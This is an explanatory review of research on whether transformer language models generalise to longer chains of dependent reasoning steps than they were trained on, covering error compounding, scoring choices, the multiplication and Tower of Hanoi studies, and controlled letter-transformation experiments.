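# Do transformer language models extrapolate to longer compositional reasoning than they were trained on? The conflicting evidence

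## What composition depth and extrapolation mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It learns from examples, and people often give it problems that need more steps than those examples did. Depth extrapolation means solving problems that need more dependent steps than any problem in the training data. Studies of whether transformers can do this have reached opposite conclusions.

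Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on chains of letter transformations. The models did well on chains with the same number of steps as those in training but failed when the number differed. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on synthetic school arithmetic with at most 21 operations per problem. It solved problems with 28 to 32 operations, and its accuracy was still around 80% on the hardest.

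The composition depth of a problem is the number of operations it takes when each one works on the output of the one before. Suppose *move* puts the first letter of a string at the end, *reverse* turns the string round, and *echo* adds a copy of the first letter at the end. Applied in that order to "cab", they give "abc", then "cba", then "cbac", so this problem has depth 3. A chain of *k* functions likewise has depth *k*. The definition assumes that no shortcut exists, but sometimes one does. A hundred reversals in a row leave the string unchanged, and a model could learn that without reversing anything.

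### How a transformer computes

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. Ye and colleagues mostly used a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. All twelve layers run once per pass, whether the problem is easy or hard.

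A forward pass yields a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the pass again. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. A model trained on worked solutions therefore learns to produce solutions token by token, including the token that ends them. That final token matters for extrapolation because the solution to a deeper problem should end later than any solution in the training data.

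Attention compares the contents of positions but by itself depends little on their order, so most designs add a position encoding. The original GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, which stays untrained if that position never occurs in training. Ye and colleagues replaced this with rotary encoding, which rotates the numbers at each position by an angle proportional to the position, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. Some models have no position encoding, including the one in the theoretical study *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Deeper problems usually take more tokens to state and solve, so a model that has learned to compose the functions can still fail at a new depth because it wasn't trained on the later positions.

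### Serial computation and written steps

Within one forward pass, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. If each layer could apply one function of the string chain, a 12-layer model could apply at most twelve per pass, however many positions it handled in parallel. Real layers don't correspond to functions this exactly. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and internal vectors of *D* numbers, the count grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, or 11,662 at the longest input. Doubling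 the prompt length adds only 20, so a chain of functions can grow in proportion to the prompt while the serial computation available for it barely grows.

Complexity theory gives the same limit in another form. Huang and colleagues summarise it this way: a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written intermediate steps can solve only problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. If a widely held conjecture is right, these problems do not include tracking one of five items through an arbitrary sequence of shuffles. Widening the layers is impractical, since *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

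Written steps, also called chain of thought or a reasoning trace, lift the bound because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Once the model has written "abc", it can apply the next function to "abc" instead of "cab", using all its layers again. It can then apply a hundred functions through a hundred modest computations instead of one very deep one. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) describes looped transformers, which get extra serial computation without writing anything by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Answering in a single pass without written steps is called implicit reasoning.

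Writing out intermediate steps makes a large practical difference. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% when fine-tuned to answer without them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues asked models to add up a series of looked-up numbers within one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing first, managed over 100.

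These limits are upper bounds on what a transformer can compute, and a model may fail long before it reaches them. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) trained GPT-2 models to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions in one pass and found that they resolved deeper operators in later layers, much as the layer argument predicts. Yet going from four layers to eight changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point at any nesting depth, so something other than the layer count was limiting those models.

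### Three tests under one name

Suppose that a training set contains chains of one and two functions, all applied to five-letter strings. With three functions there are nine ordered pairs, and the training set leaves out one of them, *reverse* then *echo*. An experimenter can now make the test harder in three ways:

- *A new combination at a seen depth.* The model gets *reverse* then *echo*. It has met both functions and has met chains of two, only not this pair.
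- *A greater depth.* The model gets three functions in a row. This is depth extrapolation.
- *A longer input at the same depth.* The model gets a familiar pair of functions and a string of twenty letters.

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) define systematicity as the ability to recombine known parts, so someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". They define productivity as the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training, which covers both greater depth and longer input. "Length generalization" is also used loosely. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses it for longer sequences in general, while Huang and colleagues use it for problems that need longer written reasoning, which in their task means greater depth.

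Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem-solving, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts, with a reward for success) often brought models above 69% on each of two skills, but in almost all cases the same models failed on problems that needed both. These failures were on new combinations of skills, so they don't show how the models would do on longer chains of one familiar skill.

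The expressions used by He branch, so their depth can vary separately from their size. One example has five operators nested only three deep, because some of them work on separate parts of the expression. Among expressions with the same number of operators, accuracy correlated with depth at −0.92 on average. Among expressions of the same depth, it correlated with the number of operators at only −0.21. Depth and size can't be separated in the string chain, because each added function also adds text, so a test of greater depth is always partly a test of longer input. In the arithmetic problems of Ye and colleagues, some of the 21 operations do not depend on one another, so the longest dependent chain is often shorter than the total count, though the model still has to write out every operation.

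How much extrapolation a test depth requires also depends on training coverage, meaning which depths, lengths and combinations the training data contain and in what proportions. For a model trained only on chains of two functions, a chain of 20 is ten times deeper than anything in training. Every training example also fits the rule "write two steps and stop" just as well as the rule "apply each function until none is left", so the data don't favour the general rule. For a model trained on chains of one to fifteen functions, 20 is only a third beyond the deepest training example, and the examples rule out any fixed number of steps. A chain of three is within this second model's training range, but the first model would have to extrapolate to it. Even a single function is outside the first model's training data.

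Training data can have gaps that measuring depth or length won't reveal. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. They built longer training strings by joining two shorter ones and used the longer of the two component runs as the label. This label is wrong when a run crossing the join is longer than both, so the joined strings included no correctly labelled examples of that case. The model's overall accuracy on long strings was high, but on strings where a run crossed the join, accuracy dropped sharply as that run outgrew the longest run in either half. It was near zero once the excess reached three symbols.

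### How errors compound

A model that has learned every function and the rule for chaining them will still make occasional errors. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the model never repairs an error, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.99, this is about 0.90 at ten steps, 0.61 at fifty and 0.37 at a hundred. The model is as reliable at the hundredth step as at the first, so lower accuracy on longer chains does not by itself show that a model failed to learn the rule.

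Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the chain length at which success drops below a chosen rate *s*, which is about ln *s* / ln *p*. At *p* = 0.99, the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising *p* to 0.999, which would barely change the score on a one-step test, extends this to 693 steps.

The formula also helps identify failures that compounding slips cannot explain. A model that solves 98% of chains at depth 2 has a step accuracy of about 0.99, which predicts 97% at depth 3. If it scores near zero at depth 3 instead, it may have learned a fixed number of steps, or it may fail at positions it did not see in training. Compounding alone can explain a gradual fall from 90% at ten steps to 61% at fifty.

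Measured curves do not follow *pⁿ* exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total, adding one word per turn. The plan and all the needed facts were in the prompt. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant step accuracy of about 0.955 would produce that result, but first-step accuracy was higher, so accuracy must have dropped along the way. Step-by-step measurements confirmed this. Part of the drop came from the growing length of the text, and part came from earlier errors, since models made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in previous turns. Models that reason in writing before each answer did not show this second effect.

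Decay may also be slower than the formula predicts. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier to predict as text accumulates. If errors concentrate at a few decision points, the *n* in the formula should count only those points, not every token. The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected, but models can notice and fix their mistakes. The formula is best used as a baseline, with step accuracy measured separately at each depth.

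### What the score counts

Most of these experiments report exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it matches the target in full. Some papers compare only the final answer, while Ye and colleagues wrote a program that also checks each calculation and the order of dependencies, so a correct answer reached through a faulty solution does not count as correct.

Partial-credit scores measure how close the output came. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the output into the target, and BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures overlap in short word sequences. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, show how much the choice can matter. If each of *L* output tokens is correct with probability *p*, exact match is roughly *p* to the power *L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly *L*(1 −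 *p*). They were explaining why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but the arithmetic works equally well for abilities that seem to vanish as problems get deeper. For an output of 20 letters it gives:

| Chance that each letter is correct | Exact match | Wrong letters on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |

The right-hand column shows a model getting steadily worse. The middle column, plotted against depth, would look like a collapse.

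Zhao and colleagues report both kinds of score. On a combination of two transformations absent from training, exact match was 0.01%, but BLEU was 0.69 out of 1 and edit distance was 0.13, where 0 is perfect. These partial-credit scores should not count as near-success, because the models wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly but got the final answer wrong. Partial credit can also overstate performance on arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, for which an output of 2724 is one edit from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000.

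Not every sharp break comes from the scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ only in their random starting point, testing them on problems longer than those they were trained on. Their results fell into separate clusters, even when a continuous error measure replaced exact match.

Studies of reinforcement learning often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. For the earlier hundred-step chain, with *q* = 0.37, this probability reaches 99% at *k* = 10. Repeated sampling therefore removes most of the effect of random slips, but a problem that the model never solves stays at zero for any *k*. Guessing can also inflate the score when few answers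 are possible. On a true-or-false question, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning adds no new skills, because the trained model's lead over the original in pass@k shrinks as *k* grows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this pattern holds only on tasks where the original model has a decent pass@k. On such tasks, extra samples let the original model catch up, and the comparison cannot show whether training would help with problems the original model could not solve.

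## Multiplication and puzzles in large general-purpose models

The best-known evidence that transformers fail on deeper problems comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three tasks that people can solve by following a fixed procedure. The first was multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each. The second was a logic grid puzzle, often called Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine each resident's house, car and favourite sport. The third was choosing numbers from a list of whole numbers, such as [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], to get the highest sum without choosing two neighbours (here 3 and 5). Dynamic programming solves this by working back from the end of the list and storing the best sum available from each position onward.

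The researchers represented each problem as a computation graph, with a node for every input, intermediate result and output, and arrows from each value to the values computed from it. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 gives 34, so the answer is 343. They call the length of the longest path through the graph reasoning depth, which is essentially composition depth. Extra digits make the graph deeper, but they also make it wider and the text longer, so multiplication does not isolate the effect of depth.

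Without extra training, the models of early 2023 got worse quickly as problems got larger. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. GPT-4 also solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

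### Fine-tuning GPT-3 up to a size limit

These scores might only have reflected a lack of training on these tasks, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on almost every problem up to a size limit. The multiplication set had about 1.8 million problems, up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The list task used every list of up to five numbers between −5 and 5, except a fifth that they held back for validation and testing. The puzzle set had about 41,000 puzzles with at most four houses and four attributes.

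After training, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on. Quanta Magazine reports that it scored 2% on four-digit by three-digit multiplication, just beyond those sizes. Its accuracy also dropped sharply on lists of six to ten numbers and on larger puzzles.

In a second round of fine-tuning, each multiplication example spelled out every digit product, every carry and the final addition, taking about 250 tokens instead of 20. The training problems went up to three digits by two. GPT-3 was again almost perfect within the training range and failed outside it, on both deeper and wider graphs. This failure is harder to explain away than the first, because with written steps the model is no longer limited to the serial computation it can do in a single pass.

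Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. To look for it, the team kept training on multiplication for 60 passes through the data without written steps, which cost $50,000, and 40 passes with them, which cost $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems.

The training data were less varied than "everything up to a limit" suggests. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible problems by ten, so about 90% of the multiplication problems were of the two largest sizes. Similarly, about 91% of the lists had exactly five numbers. The wording of the written steps may also have mattered. The solutions name each digit by its place, as in "the digit in the tens place", so a four-digit number needs a thousands-place step that never appears in solutions for three-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge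 that writing the steps differently might have worked better.

Some of the failures occurred on problem sizes the models had been trained on. They also trained GPT2-XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million products of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit by three-digit test problems. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a similar result, in which models with two to twelve layers all stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit by four-digit products after standard fine-tuning. Because these models had not learned multiplication even at the trained sizes, their results can't be used to judge whether transformers extend what they learn to longer problems.

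### Evidence for matching partial graphs

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces of computation from training, without learning the general procedure. Some parts of a product allow such shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first digits of the factors provide about 79% of the information needed to determine the product's first digit. The models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

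For each test problem, the team also counted how often its partial computations appeared in the training data. They appeared more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. This is a correlation, and the computations that appear often may also be easier.

The written steps gave more direct evidence. Fine-tuned GPT-3 sometimes got four-digit by two-digit products right, though its training with written steps included none of that size. Of those correct answers, 82.3% followed at least one faulty step. The model had evidently not derived them from the steps it wrote, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised products during its original training. The percentage covers only correct answers, which were rare outside the training range.

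In the wrong answers, errors carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered new errors. Dziri and colleagues attributed this to a failure to plan and combine steps. The same pattern would also appear if a model made occasional mistakes and then carried out every later step correctly on the wrong value.

Later work on multiplication suggests that matching is only part of the explanation. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models did better on problems that appear in a text corpus, while larger ones made more systematic mistakes, such as being off by an exact multiple of ten, as a slip in long multiplication would produce. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance.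 These models seem to carry out part of the calculation but fail to keep every digit exact.

### The argument from growing error

*Faith and Fate* also offers a mathematical argument that long chains must fail. Suppose a step that starts from a correct value goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a step that starts from a wrong value returns to the correct one with probability at most *c*. If *sₙ* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

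*sₙ* ≤ (1 − *ε*)*sₙ₋₁* + *c*(1 − *sₙ₋₁*).

As *n* grows, this bound approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). With *ε* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, accuracy on very long chains cannot exceed about 9%. Raising *c* to 0.09 raises the limit to 90%, so the conclusion depends on recovery being much rarer than error. Dziri and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a function applied to a wrong input rarely gives the right output by chance. That is reasonable for a model that never revisits earlier steps, but much less so for one that rereads and corrects its work.

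The argument also requires *ε* to stay above some fixed value however long the chain gets. It applies to any imperfect procedure, whether a transformer or a person follows it. Training depth does not appear in the argument, so it predicts a smooth decline with length and cannot explain why fine-tuned GPT-3 went from nearly perfect to 2% just past its largest training size.

For models without such fine-tuning, accumulated small errors may be enough to explain their failures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the list task with the procedure spelled out in the prompt, and every model's accuracy followed the curve that small random errors would produce.

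### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

By 2025 the leading companies had reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* move *N* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
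- *Checker Jumping:* swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing:* take *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor near a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- *Blocks World:* rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, mostly with an allowance of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. It came at 24 moves on Checker Jumping and at only 11 on River Crossing. Near the point of collapse the models wrote shorter traces, although they had most of their allowance left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of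 Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experimental design had caused the collapse. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of this comment. Some of the comment's main objections are stronger than others when checked against the original results.

At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token output limit leaves room to list the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised version. But accuracy collapsed several disks earlier, as Lawsen accepts in a corrected version of the comment. It suggests instead that models cut long lists short, and some outputs did include a statement that the list was shortened. Shortening does not explain the recorded errors, though, because a list that merely stops early contains no wrong move,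 and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirms the mistake. The revised version of the original study keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The collapse remains, because the models had mostly failed at three pairs already, where a solution exists. According to The Decoder, the replication also found that models struggled much more as complexity rose.

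Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. The recursive program is a textbook example that takes a few lines, and the computer running it carries out all 32,767 moves. The test therefore shows that the models knew the procedure, while the original experiment measured whether they could execute it themselves. A narrower complaint is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution but the checker accepted any valid one, so models may have attempted a harder problem than necessary.

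Critics also argued that a long answer gives random slips more chances to occur. In response, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always picked the most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random sampling. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without it, and those mistakes still compound.

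*A model of errors in transformers* tested the compounding explanation on Tower of Hanoi by always using ten disks, shuffling their labels to prevent recall of memorised solutions, and asking for more and more of the moves. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve again matched an accumulation of small errors. It is harder to explain this way why, in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move did not depend on puzzle size, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both.

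### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues argue that models that follow the right procedure for dozens of moves must know it, so they attribute the later mistakes to execution, not reasoning. In their running-total task, where the prompt supplies the plan, errors planted in earlier turns led to further errors, even in larger models.

Three very large models without reasoning traces (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the history were correct. Greater size had largely removed the effect of a long context, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers suggest two possible reasons why models that reason before each answer are unaffected by earlier mistakes: reinforcement learning trains them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the preceding text, and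 the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning traces, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

A second test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures count steps, but the composition depth can be much smaller. A model could add 2,176 numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues note that the task can be done in parallel and recommend that future tasks be more strictly sequential.

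### Results from 2026

The leading models now routinely multiply numbers of the sizes that GPT-4 got wrong. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025. By the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly, including the nine-digit one. The test has only seven different problems, each asked five times, and the write-up does not state whether the models could run code. The nine-digit problem is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and its product may well appear in training text because the digits form such a striking pattern.

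Small models are still weak at multiplication when they have to answer immediately. When Bolton and colleagues limited output to ten tokens, which left no room for working, Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products and Google's Gemma-4-E2B solved 2.6%.

Much stronger models still have trouble with long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzle families, and reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution is too long for a model to track. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved 1% of deep circuit problems without tools, and 44 out of 50 when they could run code. As with the Tower of Hanoi program, the models could set up a computation that they could not carry out in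 text.

Models can complete long chains when each step is reliable enough. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a function that scrambles a message through many dependent rounds, by carrying the exact intermediate state through 196 tool calls. The system repeated individual arithmetic operations and used the answer the attempts agreed on, which lowers the error rate per step. A model can also lose count of its steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that the model in the MD5 experiment sometimes lost its place when it did not write down the round number. In that paper's own tests on Qwen3 models, a written counter stayed correct.

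### Unknown training depths

These scores can't be used to measure how far a commercial model went beyond its training, because outsiders do not know which problem sizes the training data contained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, and they caution against comparing difficulty across puzzles without knowing the training distribution. The same uncertainty applies within a single puzzle. Failing at eight disks is a failure within the training range if the training data included full solutions for ten, but solving seven is extrapolation if the data stopped at five.

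Success is also hard to interpret, because a model that multiplies nine-digit numbers may have extended a procedure learned on shorter ones, or its developers may have trained it on long products. The fine-tuning of GPT-3 comes closest to a proper test, since the experimenters chose the problem sizes for training and accuracy fell just beyond the largest size they used. But GPT-3's earlier training data already contained an unknown amount of arithmetic. To measure how far test problems are from the training data, experimenters need to control all of that data, which in practice means training small models from scratch.

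## Letter transformations trained at single lengths

Zhao and colleagues built DataAlchemy, a program that generates strings of letters with operations to perform on them, and trained transformers from scratch on only this data. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that works close to the training data but fails even a short way outside it. How broadly that conclusion applies depends on what the training data contained, which is unusually easy to check with DataAlchemy.

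Most of the experiments use four-letter strings and two operations. *Rotate* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so A becomes N and N becomes A. *Shift* moves the first letter of the string to the end. For example, rotating FACE gives SNPR, and shifting SNPR gives NPRS.

The model receives the string followed by a symbol for each operation. It has to write the intermediate string, SNPR, with the symbol for the remaining operation, then an answer marker and the final string, NPRS. A program checks the written step and the answer separately.

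### Pairs of operations missing from training

Two operations make four ordered pairs. In one set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained models on some of these pairs and tested them on another, so the depth stayed at two. Models scored 100% when the test pair was also the training pair. On new pairs, the written steps and the answers came apart:

| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Written step correct | Answer correct |
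|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

One model had to rotate AAAD twice. It correctly wrote NNNQ and the symbol for another rotation, but then shifted the string to NNQN instead of rotating it back to AAAD. The only pair in its training data that began with *rotate* was rotate–shift. Every training example therefore fitted both the rule "after a rotation, shift" and the rule "apply the operation you have just written down", which would have solved the new pair. As Zhao and colleagues say, the model failed to learn the more general rule, but nothing in its training data favoured that rule over the other.

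Rotating twice by 13 places returns the original string, so the correct answer here was a copy of the input, which the training data almost never required. This can't be the main cause of the failure, because accuracy on shift–shift was just as low.

The perfect answers in the lower half of the table have a simpler explanation. *Rotate* changes letters and *shift* changes positions, so their order doesn't affect the result. A model that had learned only rotate–shift could apply it when asked for shift–rotate and still get the right answer, despite writing the wrong intermediate string. Any chain of these two operations on four letters, however long, has one of only eight overall effects (zero to three shifts, with or without a rotation). The number of operations in a DataAlchemy problem therefore overstates the minimum depth needed to solve it.

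In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues added a third operation whose order relative to *shift* does matter. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every written step and every answer wrong. Models trained on several pairs and tested on a new one got the full chain right less than 10% of the time. So the failure isn't specific to rotation. But these training sets still combined only two operations at a time, so leaving out a pair could again make one operation a reliable sign of the next.

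The result changes with more operations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) used six functions and trained three-layer models on a random 80% of the possible sequences of a given length (for example, about 29 of the 36 possible pairs). Models that wrote out their intermediate results were nearly perfect on the remaining 20%, at every length from two to six functions.

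One of their two sets of functions consists of random letter substitutions. The researchers compared sequences of these substitutions on 1,000 strings and found no two with the same effect, so a model could not succeed by treating a new sequence as a familiar one. Models trained only on final answers scored zero on new sequences from this set, while models that wrote out their steps remained nearly perfect. Transformers can therefore recombine familiar operations in new pairs if they write out the steps and the training data contain enough other pairs.

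Zhao and colleagues also measured how quickly further training improved their models on the new kind of problem. Only about 1.5 examples of it in every 10,000 were enough for high accuracy, or about 69 examples if the data contained each of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings once. The researchers describe such training as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. Alternatively, the model may already have been able to perform both operations and needed only a few examples to learn which one to apply. Models improved faster when the new problems were more like the old ones, as expected under either explanation.

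### Strings of four letters only

Another experiment kept the depth at two and varied the string length. The models, trained only on four-letter strings, scored 100% on new four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters.

When asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. TYYV is the correct answer for the first four letters, IGLL, so the model had performed both operations but dropped the fifth letter. All the strings in its training data had four letters.

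Padding each training example to a fixed length with blank tokens did not help, but joining examples together and cutting the text into segments did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the joined text exposed the model to a range of effective lengths, whereas the padded examples all had the same one. Their own experiments thus provide evidence that the lack of variety in training contributed to the failure.

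In other tests, models trained only on queries with the letters A to M failed on queries with N to Z. For *rotate*, this is partly because the models lacked information. Letters are arbitrary symbols to a model, so it can't infer what N becomes from its position in the alphabet. But a shift requires only copying, and models got that wrong on new letters too. For example, one model wrote AACE when asked to shift NNNQ.

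The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query at random. In one of their examples, deleting one of the two operation symbols turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem. Part of the measured sensitivity to format therefore comes from changes in the number of steps.

### The depths in training and in the tests

In the experiment on depth, the models trained on chains of two operations failed on chains of one and chains of three.

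The failure at depth one is the more informative result because neither limits on serial computation nor compounding mistakes can explain it. A single operation needs less computation than two and leaves less room for errors to accumulate. In one example, a model trained on double rotations had to rotate AABD once, which gives NNOQ. Its written step was NOAZNNOQ, which ends with the correct result, but it then answered AABD, the result of rotating twice. The model had learned to produce two-step solutions and did so regardless of how many operations the query contained.

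Zhao and colleagues then replaced part of the depth-two training data with problems of depth one or depth three, keeping the total the same. Accuracy at the added depth rose with its share of the data, but accuracy at depth two fell when too few depth-two examples remained.

This mixing experiment comes closest to training on a range of depths, but it does not test extrapolation from a range. One mixture contains depths one and two, the other contains depths two and three, and the researchers tested the models on the same depths they were trained on. Testing extrapolation would require trying depth three after training on one and two, or depth four after training on two and three. None of the conditions they describe trains on several depths and tests on a deeper one. The experiment shows that models learn a depth when examples of it are added, but it provides little evidence about whether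 they can go beyond all the depths they have seen.

The same limit applies to larger models. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on the letter problems, both models scored 100% at depth two and 0% at depth one. At depth three, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.26%. On an unseen pair of operations, they scored 8.52% and 0.01%, respectively.

These models failed even though they had already read large amounts of text containing lists and calculations of many lengths. But the fine-tuning was narrow and ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, several times the number of possible four-letter strings. Training that long on two-step solutions could well teach a model always to write two steps, whatever it could do before. The result is a useful warning about narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how far a model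 would get after fine-tuning on several depths.

### The case for generality

Zhao and colleagues make a serious case that their findings extend beyond one small network. They trained GPT and LLaMA models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and averaged the controlled experiments over three runs. Larger models did better on data in or close to the training distribution, and they learned faster from added examples. Their performance still collapsed on data further from that distribution, with the same kinds of errors. Varying the randomness of the output over a wide range made little difference. The researchers infer from these results that the distance between training and test data matters more than the choice of model.

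The evidence supports that comparison, at least for the models tested. But all of these checks vary the model while the training data stay equally narrow. Making the network about 50,000 times larger does not add a training example that rules out a procedure with a fixed number of steps. To test whether broader training data would produce a general procedure, the researchers would have needed to vary the number of training depths as systematically as the number of parameters.

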